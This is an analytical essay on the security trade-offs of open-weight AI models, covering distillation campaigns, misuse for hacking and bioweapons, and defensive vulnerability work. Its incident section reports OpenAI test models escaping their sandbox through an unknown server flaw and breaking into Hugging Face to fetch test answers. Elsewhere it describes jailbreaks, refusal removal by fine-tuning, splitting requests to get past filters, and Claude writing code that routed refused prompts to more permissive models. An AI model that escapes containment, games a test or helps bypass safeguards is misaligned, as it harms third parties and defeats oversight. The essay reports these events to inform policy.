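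A few thousand good answers from a closed model can help train another model. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples and used these to further train Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Military researchers also train models on closed-model output. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published as Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026), included one by researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified work, so they had GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a domestic model on the summaries to run inside military networks. An open-weight model would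 have made this step unnecessary because they could have run it inside those networks.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers who spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is valuable training material. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

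Anthropic said it traced the accounts through IP addresses, payment patterns and other data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic competes with all three companies and did not publish the underlying records. None of the three had replied when TechInformed reported the allegations. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek that month in a letter to the House Select Committee on China.

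The US government repeated the accusation in April. On 16 April the House Select Committee on China published an investigation which found that China was extracting abilities from American developers through "industrial-scale fraud" as well as smuggling chips, according to the committee's summary, *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). A week later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made much the same accusation in a memo to federal agencies, though he named no companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 29 April the two House committees opened the joint investigation that led to November's report. They gave distillation as one reason in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security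 Risks* (2026).

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name). According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the activity had involved billions of tokens over millions of interactions since late 2024.

Moonshot had already denied in July that it built Kimi K3 through distillation, crediting its own innovations. China's government accused Washington of "hegemonism" and said American firms did similar things. In talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment, according to a US official quoted by Reuters.

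The same official said Washington regarded distillation as the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, data and model design. Mahmood supports the American view because Chinese models have stayed a few months behind, a pattern he thinks independent research would be unlikely to produce. But the gap that Epoch AI measured has not been steady, and a developer who learned only from published research would also trail the leaders. Chan, at the same hearing, agreed that the campaigns were serious but said they did not fully explain China's progress, since Chinese laboratories publish innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine. Distillation also probably supplements ordinary training, because it involves billions of tokens and a large model is trained on trillions,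 although the distilled tokens may be the most useful ones.

Distillation weakens chip controls much as published weights do. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that its appeal was that the output of one expensive query could be reused. Anthropic, which supports the controls, argues that extraction at scale requires advanced chips. Both can be right, because imitating a model takes fewer chips than developing an original one, but a developer still needs chips to train and run the imitation. Withholding weights therefore slows China less than it would if closed models could not be distilled, but it still denies China the complete model.

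### States with weaker AI industries

Iran, North Korea and Russia have no AI developers as capable as China's best and could not soon build models comparable to the open ones, so open weights as a whole probably add more to their abilities than to China's. But they can download Chinese models as easily as American ones. If Kimi K3 is as good as the American model under discussion, blocking the American release would not reduce the capabilities available to Iran's armed forces.

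Chips are a tighter limit for these states than for China, which can make its own. But a hacking unit needs far less hardware than an army that wants AI in every headquarters, and small models run on ordinary computers. North Korea could therefore benefit from an open-weight release even if it could never run the largest models at scale.

There is little public evidence on these states. Mahmood told Congress that Iran had used weapons systems "powered by Chinese AI technology" against American forces, but he did not say that the technology was an open-weight model. The Washington Post article he cited was about Chinese firms marketing intelligence on US forces. He also said that OpenAI had reported distillation attempts from Russia, which suggests that someone there wanted more than the free models offered.

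These states would have more to gain from an American release if China stopped publishing its best models. Its draft export controls suggest it might, and some Chinese companies have already become more cautious. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Copies of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 will stay in circulation but become outdated. If China withheld their successors, a strong American open-weight model could become the best one available to Iran or North Korea.

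## Misuse by criminals and terrorists: cyberattacks and biological weapons

Criminals and terrorists have fewer ways to get a strong model than a government does. They cannot afford to train one, and hardly any could steal one or run a distillation campaign through thousands of accounts. They can pay for hosted access, but the provider can refuse their requests or ban them, which it cannot do once they have a model's weights. One skilled person can remove an open-weight model's refusals and post the altered copy for others to use without that skill. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model already has a version with its refusals removed.

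Criminals already use open-weight image generators, which are good enough for their purpose. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the largest open-weight language models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. Zhipu, which publishes such models, co-wrote the framework and has an interest in that conclusion. But it fits a finding by the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reported that the firm had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which its researchers think costs hackers too much to run. Hosting companies rent out cheaper models by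 the token, however, and at the rates AISI compared, a long simulated attack with DeepSeek V4 Pro costs little more than a dollar. A criminal who rents a model gives up some secrecy, because the hosting company can keep logs.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make them. Other developers had usually reported how often their open-weight models refused harmful requests, a poor measure of risk when anyone can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of chip time but could not train such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training tools on the larger model,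 gpt-oss-120b.

The researchers began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero with little loss of general ability. For biology, they trained it to answer questions with a web browser, using scientific question sets and laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a small program or system to retrieve hidden text.

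The researchers' own biology tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, mistakes in protocols and long written answers about biological threats. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more. The hacking tests consisted of professional-level puzzles kept out of the training set and five simulated networks. The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The biology tests also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

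After the hostile training, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on practical laboratory knowledge and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. But when it lacked the hostile training and the browser, at least one other open-weight model matched or nearly matched it on most tests. On SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528.

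The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. Every model, including o3, scored zero on the simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but not while trying to stay hidden on a live network.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, and the company published the weights. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small but warned developers to watch absolute risk too, since small increases can accumulate over successive releases.

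OpenAI gave only its own model, gpt-oss, the hostile training, so the comparison understated what an attacker could do with the others. It may also have understated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, since the training sets were small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR's remaining concern was what score would count as High. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests. It fell short only on ProtocolQA, which asks the model to find errors in laboratory protocols, so much depended on that test. When METR asked about the thresholds, OpenAI replied that it had set them in advance but did not disclose them, so outsiders can check the scores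 but not the conclusion OpenAI drew from them.

### How far later models have moved

The 2025 result on hacking is out of date. None of the models in OpenAI's study could complete an attack on even an easy simulated network unaided. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack once in ten runs, and by the end of October 2026 GLM-5.3 had completed three of the 13 multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests. The networks differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the change from no completed attacks to some is real.

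Open-weight models are also improving at building exploits. ExploitBench measures the share of milestones towards a working browser attack that a model reaches. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 reached 21 per cent and Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview reached 57 per cent. Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, reached 32 per cent in a later CAISI test.

OpenAI's study helps to explain the change. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general faults rather than a lack of hacking skill. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, and training it on hacking did not fix these faults. Developers have since worked on the same general skills because commercial coding assistants need them too. An attacker can now get them by downloading a newer model, without training it for malicious use.

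### Documented attacks and how investigators attribute them

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published one of the most detailed public accounts of a Chinese open-weight model running an attack. It found that a Chinese-speaking hacker had connected DeepSeek, without downloading its weights, to an agent program that could search for vulnerable servers and try to break into them. In a session in May 2026, the agent gave up on one software product as a poor target, chose a more widespread one and fetched published attack code. Unit 42 could recover no further instructions from the hacker for these steps. Every autonomous break-in attempt failed because the servers' settings happened to block it. Working by hand, the same hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

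The hacker reached DeepSeek through the company's own API, so DeepSeek could in principle have refused the requests. Unit 42 thinks the hacker chose DeepSeek because it had few safeguards. The hacker had also tried Western models. OpenAI confirmed that its systems had refused requests and disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign, before Unit 42 shared its findings.

Unit 42 could name the model only because the agent mistakenly opened the hacker's home directory to the internet, exposing session logs, API keys and lists of targets. Activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, then led the investigators to the city of Zhuhai. Investigators who have evidence only from the victim's side can learn much less.

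TeamT5 also worked from scripts and logs it had obtained. It told reporters that it could not always identify the model, and said only that the one used in an attack on a Taiwanese company's email system was likely DeepSeek. It found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine tasks to AI. AI may not be the only reason for the increase, and these groups are not ordinary criminals, but criminals can hand the same tasks to AI.

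Ambiguous terms add to the uncertainty. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentioned research by the company Dream, which found that "open-source AI agents" had carried out an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is the program that directs a model, and an open-source agent can direct a closed model, so the phrase does not establish that the attackers used open weights.

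Criminals use closed models too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters who used Claude in a string of data thefts. In one theft, they went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They also spent roughly three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a victim. In a separate case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator but was less consistent when the operator split the work into small, innocent-looking pieces.

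The marginal risk of open weights is smaller because some criminals already get help from closed models, as in these cases. But the attackers Anthropic caught used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards. Criminals stopped by those safeguards can wait for an open-weight model of similar ability, and AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind. During that time, defenders use the same abilities to repair their software.

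The public record probably undercounts misuse of open-weight models. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own logs for misuse and publish what they find, but no company has the logs of a model that an attacker runs privately.

### Biological weapons: from "no added risk" to "cannot rule it out"

NTIA concluded in 2024 that no model then available gave a would-be maker of biological weapons more than the internet already offered. Within about a year, leading developers would no longer say that about their strongest models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which it called a precaution prompted by the model's rising scores on evaluations. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as having High capability in biology.

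Both ratings rest largely on test scores. For security, the important measure is uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with the model than without it. Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving some novices the model and others only the internet, then comparing their results. Benchmarks are a cheaper substitute that test steps where people tend to get stuck, such as working out why an experiment failed. A model can pass them and still be of little use to someone who lacks materials, equipment or lab experience.

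The question has since widened to include experts as well as novices. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its 2025 models, including Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous research. It said it could not give the same assurance about its current models and had therefore restricted a wide range of biological questions on its newest ones.

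Open-weight models have probably passed the level of ability at which developers began to worry that models could help novices make biological weapons. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out five months after ChatGPT Agent. On GPQA, whose science questions include biology, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent, level with the closed Opus 4.8. General ability is an imperfect guide to biological ability, since a developer can give a model little training in one field. But the gpt-oss result may no longer apply to the open-weight models now available.

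The safeguards on these models are also weaker, even before anyone removes them. GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building exploits with no stated malicious purpose. CBS News reported that Mindgard spent a week getting around the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, which then offered instructions for explosives and chemical weapons. Neither test shows that the answers were correct. CAISI scored only compliance and detail, and wrong instructions could hinder an attacker.

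### The September 2026 disclosure

Anthropic's September report also described five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. The users were working scientists in regions where Anthropic does not sell access, and some of their projects had state support. Anthropic did not assert that any of them intended harm, as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* noted. The cases therefore provide little evidence about terrorists, but they do show a good deal about what a provider can detect and stop.

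The first began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed work would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and it would take place at a military research institute. That combination led Anthropic to investigate. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude through American servers. The platform used a service that retains no data, which hid what its customers asked.

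In another case, a researcher spent weeks discussing experiments on how highly lethal bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this on its better models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest. Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. A third customer, working through a reseller, used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. The filters hardly interfered because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, whereas these users were experts studying new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons.

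The disclosure is strong evidence that monitoring is useful. A single blocked request led investigators to a network. They could read its customers' requests, see which institutions were behind them, ban accounts, and warn other AI companies and government authorities. If the scientists had run an open-weight model in their own laboratories, Anthropic would have seen nothing. A later search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses.

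It is also evidence against relying on closed models. The scientists gained access despite the regional ban, and three of the five projects ran largely unhindered. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days of the bans, then changed the platform so that prompts Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator described the job as fixing excessive refusals. The virus research continued, and Claude edited its write-ups.

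Closed access is therefore weakest when a more permissive model is available, and a capable open-weight model remains available permanently. Anthropic concludes that developers must combine filters with user identity checks and record keeping. This conclusion favors Anthropic commercially because it sells hosted access, but the company's own failures support it.

### Protection that survives release

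Filtering the training data is the most promising protection for an open-weight model, but it has had mixed results. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out harmful text and roughly halved the weight given to several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without that halving. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology, so the halving had no clear effect.

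*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested stricter filtering of training data. The researchers removed documents that touched on biological threats, using several stages of screening, and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted these attacks more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training, Casper and colleagues noted, but it also removed many harmless documents.

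Kimi K3 is about 400 times larger than those test models. It is unclear whether bigger models, which learn more from each document, need much more thorough filtering. A developer may also not find out that a filter failed until after an expensive training run.

A more immediate gap is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. OpenAI's study suggests this matters in practice, because most of gpt-oss's gains in biology came from removing refusals and from the web browser. Filtering therefore works best for knowledge that an attacker cannot easily look up.

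It also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues found that removing a whole scientific field can give lasting protection, but removing a narrow topic, or examples of bad behavior such as toxic language, does not. Whether it would work against hacking is an open question, because the knowledge that lets a model attack software also lets it write and repair software, and few developers would publish a model that couldn't write or repair software.

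Other researchers try to make the finished model resist retraining. They typically simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights so that the fine-tuning achieves less. According to *Deep Ignorance*, methods applied after the main training had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to increase how much of both an attacker needs.

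Some attackers can more easily afford to break these defences than others. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million tokens, a small fraction of what OpenAI's imagined attacker could process with a million dollars of chip time. Such defences could stop an amateur working alone, unless someone better funded breaks them and posts the resulting model for the amateur to download.

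## Finding and repairing software vulnerabilities

Defenders can use an open-weight model to find and repair the flaws that attackers exploit. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that attackers already use AI agents and that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the same abilities. His company's business depends on open models, but many security engineers would agree with him. However, finding a flaw is only the first step in repairing it, and open weights help with some steps much more than others.

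### From a flaw to a repaired computer

A defender begins by searching code for mistakes, such as letting a program accept more data than it has room to store. Someone then has to confirm that the mistake is real, usually by building an input that makes the program crash. A programmer or a model writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, and tests whether it works without breaking anything else. The software's maintainers, who may be a company or a few volunteers, ship the patch in an update. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the update, and their computers stay exposed until they do.

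Open weights help most with finding vulnerabilities and confirming that they are real. A bank can search its private code on its own machines, though this privacy advantage is smaller for open-source software, since anyone can already read the code. To confirm a bug, a model with its refusals removed will build an input that crashes the program, which a closed model's filters may mistake for an attack. Low prices also help because a thorough search takes many attempts. A volunteer who maintains a widely used package can start without applying for access.

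A model can also draft and test a patch, but a hospital still has to be willing to take a scanner out of service to install it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, operators of critical infrastructure often run customised equipment on which they struggle to test patches, if they can patch it at all. The obstacles in these cases are staffing, downtime and old hardware, whether the model that found the flaw was open or closed.

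### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-known case for open-weight models in defence began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that each require a working attack on a known software flaw. OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its usual filters to measure their full ability. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, only to an internal server that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, Artifactory, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

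OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and Hugging Face shut them out two days later, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. They got in through the system that processes datasets uploaded by users, then collected credentials and reached the production database that held the test's solutions. Schneier (2026) reported in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI realised its part only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

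Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and this system flagged the intrusion. Its staff then had to reconstruct the agents' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the material to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models they tried as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

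The investigators switched to Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimated that this took hours instead of days. Because the model ran in-house, neither the log nor the credentials in it went to an outside company.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, concluded that American developers should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models perform freely. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising companies to have a capable model checked and ready on their own machines before an attack. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. Mint's headline, *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*, credits GLM-5.2 with ending the attack, but in its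 written account Hugging Face credits the model only with analysing the log. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, did tell CNBC that the model helped to contain the intrusion quickly, which is plausible if the analysis showed staff which credentials to cancel.

The incident is good evidence that an open-weight model was adequate for this job, but much weaker evidence on the wider dispute. Nobody gave the same log to a closed model with its filters off, so the two cannot be compared. Hugging Face also has its own AI engineers and chips, which a small water utility lacks. Reading a log after a break-in is a different task from finding and repairing flaws beforehand. The incident also does not show how attackers with open weights would fare against such a defence, because the intruders here were closed models whose developer had removed their safeguards.

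### What the AI Cyber Challenge tested

Better evidence on finding and patching comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven of the 42 semi-final teams reached the final, where their systems had to work for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers planted flaws, most of them modelled on past ones, in real open-source programs. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of the final. A patch earned up to six points and a demonstration of a flaw up to two.

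Together the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA gives these results as 86 and 68 per cent, up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semi-final a year earlier. The 68 per cent is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA's results page describes it as a share of those the teams identified. The teams patched 80 per cent of the flaws they found. The percentages are lower in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, which used an earlier total of 70. The teams also found real flaws that nobody had planted. ARPA-H, the health research agency that co-sponsored the contest, counted 18 of them and 11 patches in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 patches.

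DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but that figure covers every scored success, including demonstrations that a flaw exists, and not only repairs. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. This overstates the cost per repair for someone running a single system, because several teams often fixed the same flaw, but it is a better guide to the order of magnitude of that cost.

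Checking the patches may cost more than writing them. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simple patching agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Running the model cost about $340, while checking the results by hand took two reviewers a total of two person-weeks. They found that 46 of the 110 patches that had passed the automatic tests were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds, and others changed how the program behaved in ways the tests didn't cover. Among the finalists, about four in five patches from the top two teams were correct, but fewer than one in three from the third-placed team were.

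### Which models the finalists used

Most of the code the finalists published sends requests to closed models, although news reports often call the results open-source AI because the code is public. Theori, which came third, mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Two of the seven teams fine-tuned open-weight models, and Zhang and colleagues found that only one of them used its model in the final.

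This counts against any claim that defenders need open weights to find flaws. It is weaker evidence that open weights don't help them, because the contest removed most of the reasons to choose an open-weight model. The target code was already public, so privacy did not matter. Leading AI companies had donated more than $1 million in credits, Cybersecurity Dive reported, and five of the seven teams spent less than a quarter of their allowance for models. Fine-tuning was expensive and uncertain, and suitable training data was hard to get. The open-weight models of mid-2025 were also far weaker at hacking than today's. Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate track for open models in future contests, which would be a fairer test.

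DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and had earned $830,000. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, the second-placed team, argued that such tools cost much less than using Claude directly, which might cost a company $50,000 or more and find only trivial bugs. He has a rival tool to promote, and its low cost comes from using a model sparingly, not from open weights. Theori has had trouble finding customers in critical infrastructure, and its researcher Tyler Nighswander said it had signed agreements with fewer than five such organisations.

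Closed models have continued to find serious flaws in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models reviewed Artifactory and found vulnerabilities beyond the one they had used to escape. Willison (2026) noted on 28 July that the release notes for a new version of Artifactory credited OpenAI with eight catalogued flaws. OpenAI had identified the attack only nine days earlier, so Artifactory's maker shipped the repairs quickly, but every company that runs its own copy still had to install them.

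### Gold Eagle

The federal government has tried to shorten the time between finding a flaw and installing the patch. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a software vulnerability clearing house that President Trump had ordered on 2 June (White House, 2026). The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) take part. Gold Eagle collects reports from government and industry, checks them, removes duplicates, ranks the rest and sends repair advice to those affected. It coordinates this work but does not order companies to fix anything (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

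Specialists were doubtful a month after the launch. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris of the consultancy Luta Security said the university centre receiving the reports had too few analysts, and that a central store of unrepaired flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers. Alex Stamos, a security executive, argued that Congress had already given CISA the job of warning people about vulnerabilities, and that the administration had since hollowed out the agency. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, was more positive, and thought government had an important role in telling people about flaws and what to do about them. In September CISA began running a replacement for the reporting system itself, according to SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated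 vulnerability disclosure* (2026). The university no longer has to host the system, but adding analysts would require more money.

Lorenc and Moussouris also differ on how much trouble false reports cause. Lorenc called the worry "probably a bit outdated", because organisations using Mythos and similar models have become much better at separating real flaws from invented ones. Writing for Luta Security, Moussouris described open-source maintainers as drowning in AI-generated reports. They may disagree because a company with a strong model can screen what it finds, whereas a volunteer receives reports from everybody, including people with weak models and no training. A new open-weight model will increase the number of reports, and it will relieve volunteers only if they have the time and hardware to run it.

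### Attackers need only one flaw

The main objection to the defensive case is that finding flaws has become faster than fixing them. In March 2026 the security company Mandiant reported that patches arrived an average of seven days after the first exploits. The Internet Governance Project (2026), summarising a panel held for Congress, put the time between finding a flaw and having code to attack it at mere seconds, because models like Mythos write the code as they find the flaw. Attackers don't have to test patches for side effects, ship them or persuade factories to install them, as defenders do. Publishing a strong model therefore speeds up nearly all of the attacker's work but only part of the defender's.

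Repairs also bring little protection until they are nearly complete. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and an attacker has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding each one. If nobody repairs any, the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^100). Repairing 50 of them only reduces this to 92 per cent, and repairing 90 reduces it to 40 per cent. A model that helps defenders find half the flaws may therefore protect them less than it seems.

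One reply is that defenders can look first. A company that checks its code before release can fix a flaw before any attacker has seen the program, and without having to ship a patch or get users to install it. The AI Cyber Challenge included a version of this task, in which systems examined recent changes to a program. The teams found 22 planted flaws that conventional testing with automatically generated inputs had missed, and 15 of them were in such changes. Models seem to be good at this kind of search, which lets defenders skip the slowest steps.

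Repairing an open-source package can also protect industrial equipment whose makers never dealt with the people who found the flaw, because equipment makers routinely build such packages into their devices. But a device that nobody updates may remain vulnerable for years.

The arithmetic also assumes that one flaw is enough, but an intruder usually has to get from the first machine to something valuable and can be caught on the way. Hugging Face failed to keep the agents out but detected them and cut them off before they altered any public model. The agents had access for most of a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day. Better detection protects even systems that their owners can't patch.

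These replies are convincing for actively maintained software, but much less so for old equipment in hospitals, water plants and factories. In the first months after a strong model is released, attackers could exploit that equipment faster than its owners could repair or replace it. This is the best argument for giving defenders a capable model before the public gets the weights.

### Vetted access to closed models

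Providers can also verify defenders' identities and then give them a closed model with looser restrictions. OpenAI does this through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak bring together selected companies to use the providers' models. Participants get models that are some months ahead of the best open-weight ones, and the provider keeps control of the weights.

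Vetting has to happen before the emergency, however. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the intrusion, by which time the investigators had turned to GLM-5.2. Even with approval, they would have had to send a log containing live credentials to an outside company. If that company had been OpenAI, Hugging Face would unknowingly have given the evidence to the developer of the intruders. That might have explained the intrusion sooner, but few victims would choose to share evidence with the intruders' developer.

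Access can also disappear for reasons that have nothing to do with the customer. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that users had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Fable was evidently available again by mid-July, when Hugging Face tried it, but a security team that relied on either model would have had to find another in the meantime. Small defenders may have trouble getting access in the first place, because a provider can verify a bank far more easily than an unpaid maintainer who works under a pseudonym in another country.

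Vetted access is better for searching public code, where the strongest model finds the most and secrecy isn't a concern. Open weights are better for private code and live incidents, and as a reserve when a provider cuts off access. Keeping that reserve doesn't require every new model to be open. A release helps defenders only to the extent that it improves on what they can already download or get through vetting. Analysts make the same comparison when they assess marginal risk. Hugging Face already had a model that could read its log, so a stronger one would probably have added little. A stronger model could add more for a company that is searching secret code for subtle flaws and cannot send that code to a provider.

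## American innovation and the military's supply of AI

Supporters of publishing model weights argue that it keeps the United States ahead in AI because it makes the technology cheaper, lets companies and universities adapt it, forces closed developers to compete, and leads foreigners to build on American models. They add that it would give the armed forces more suppliers to choose from. Each claim is plausible, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

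### The July 2026 letter

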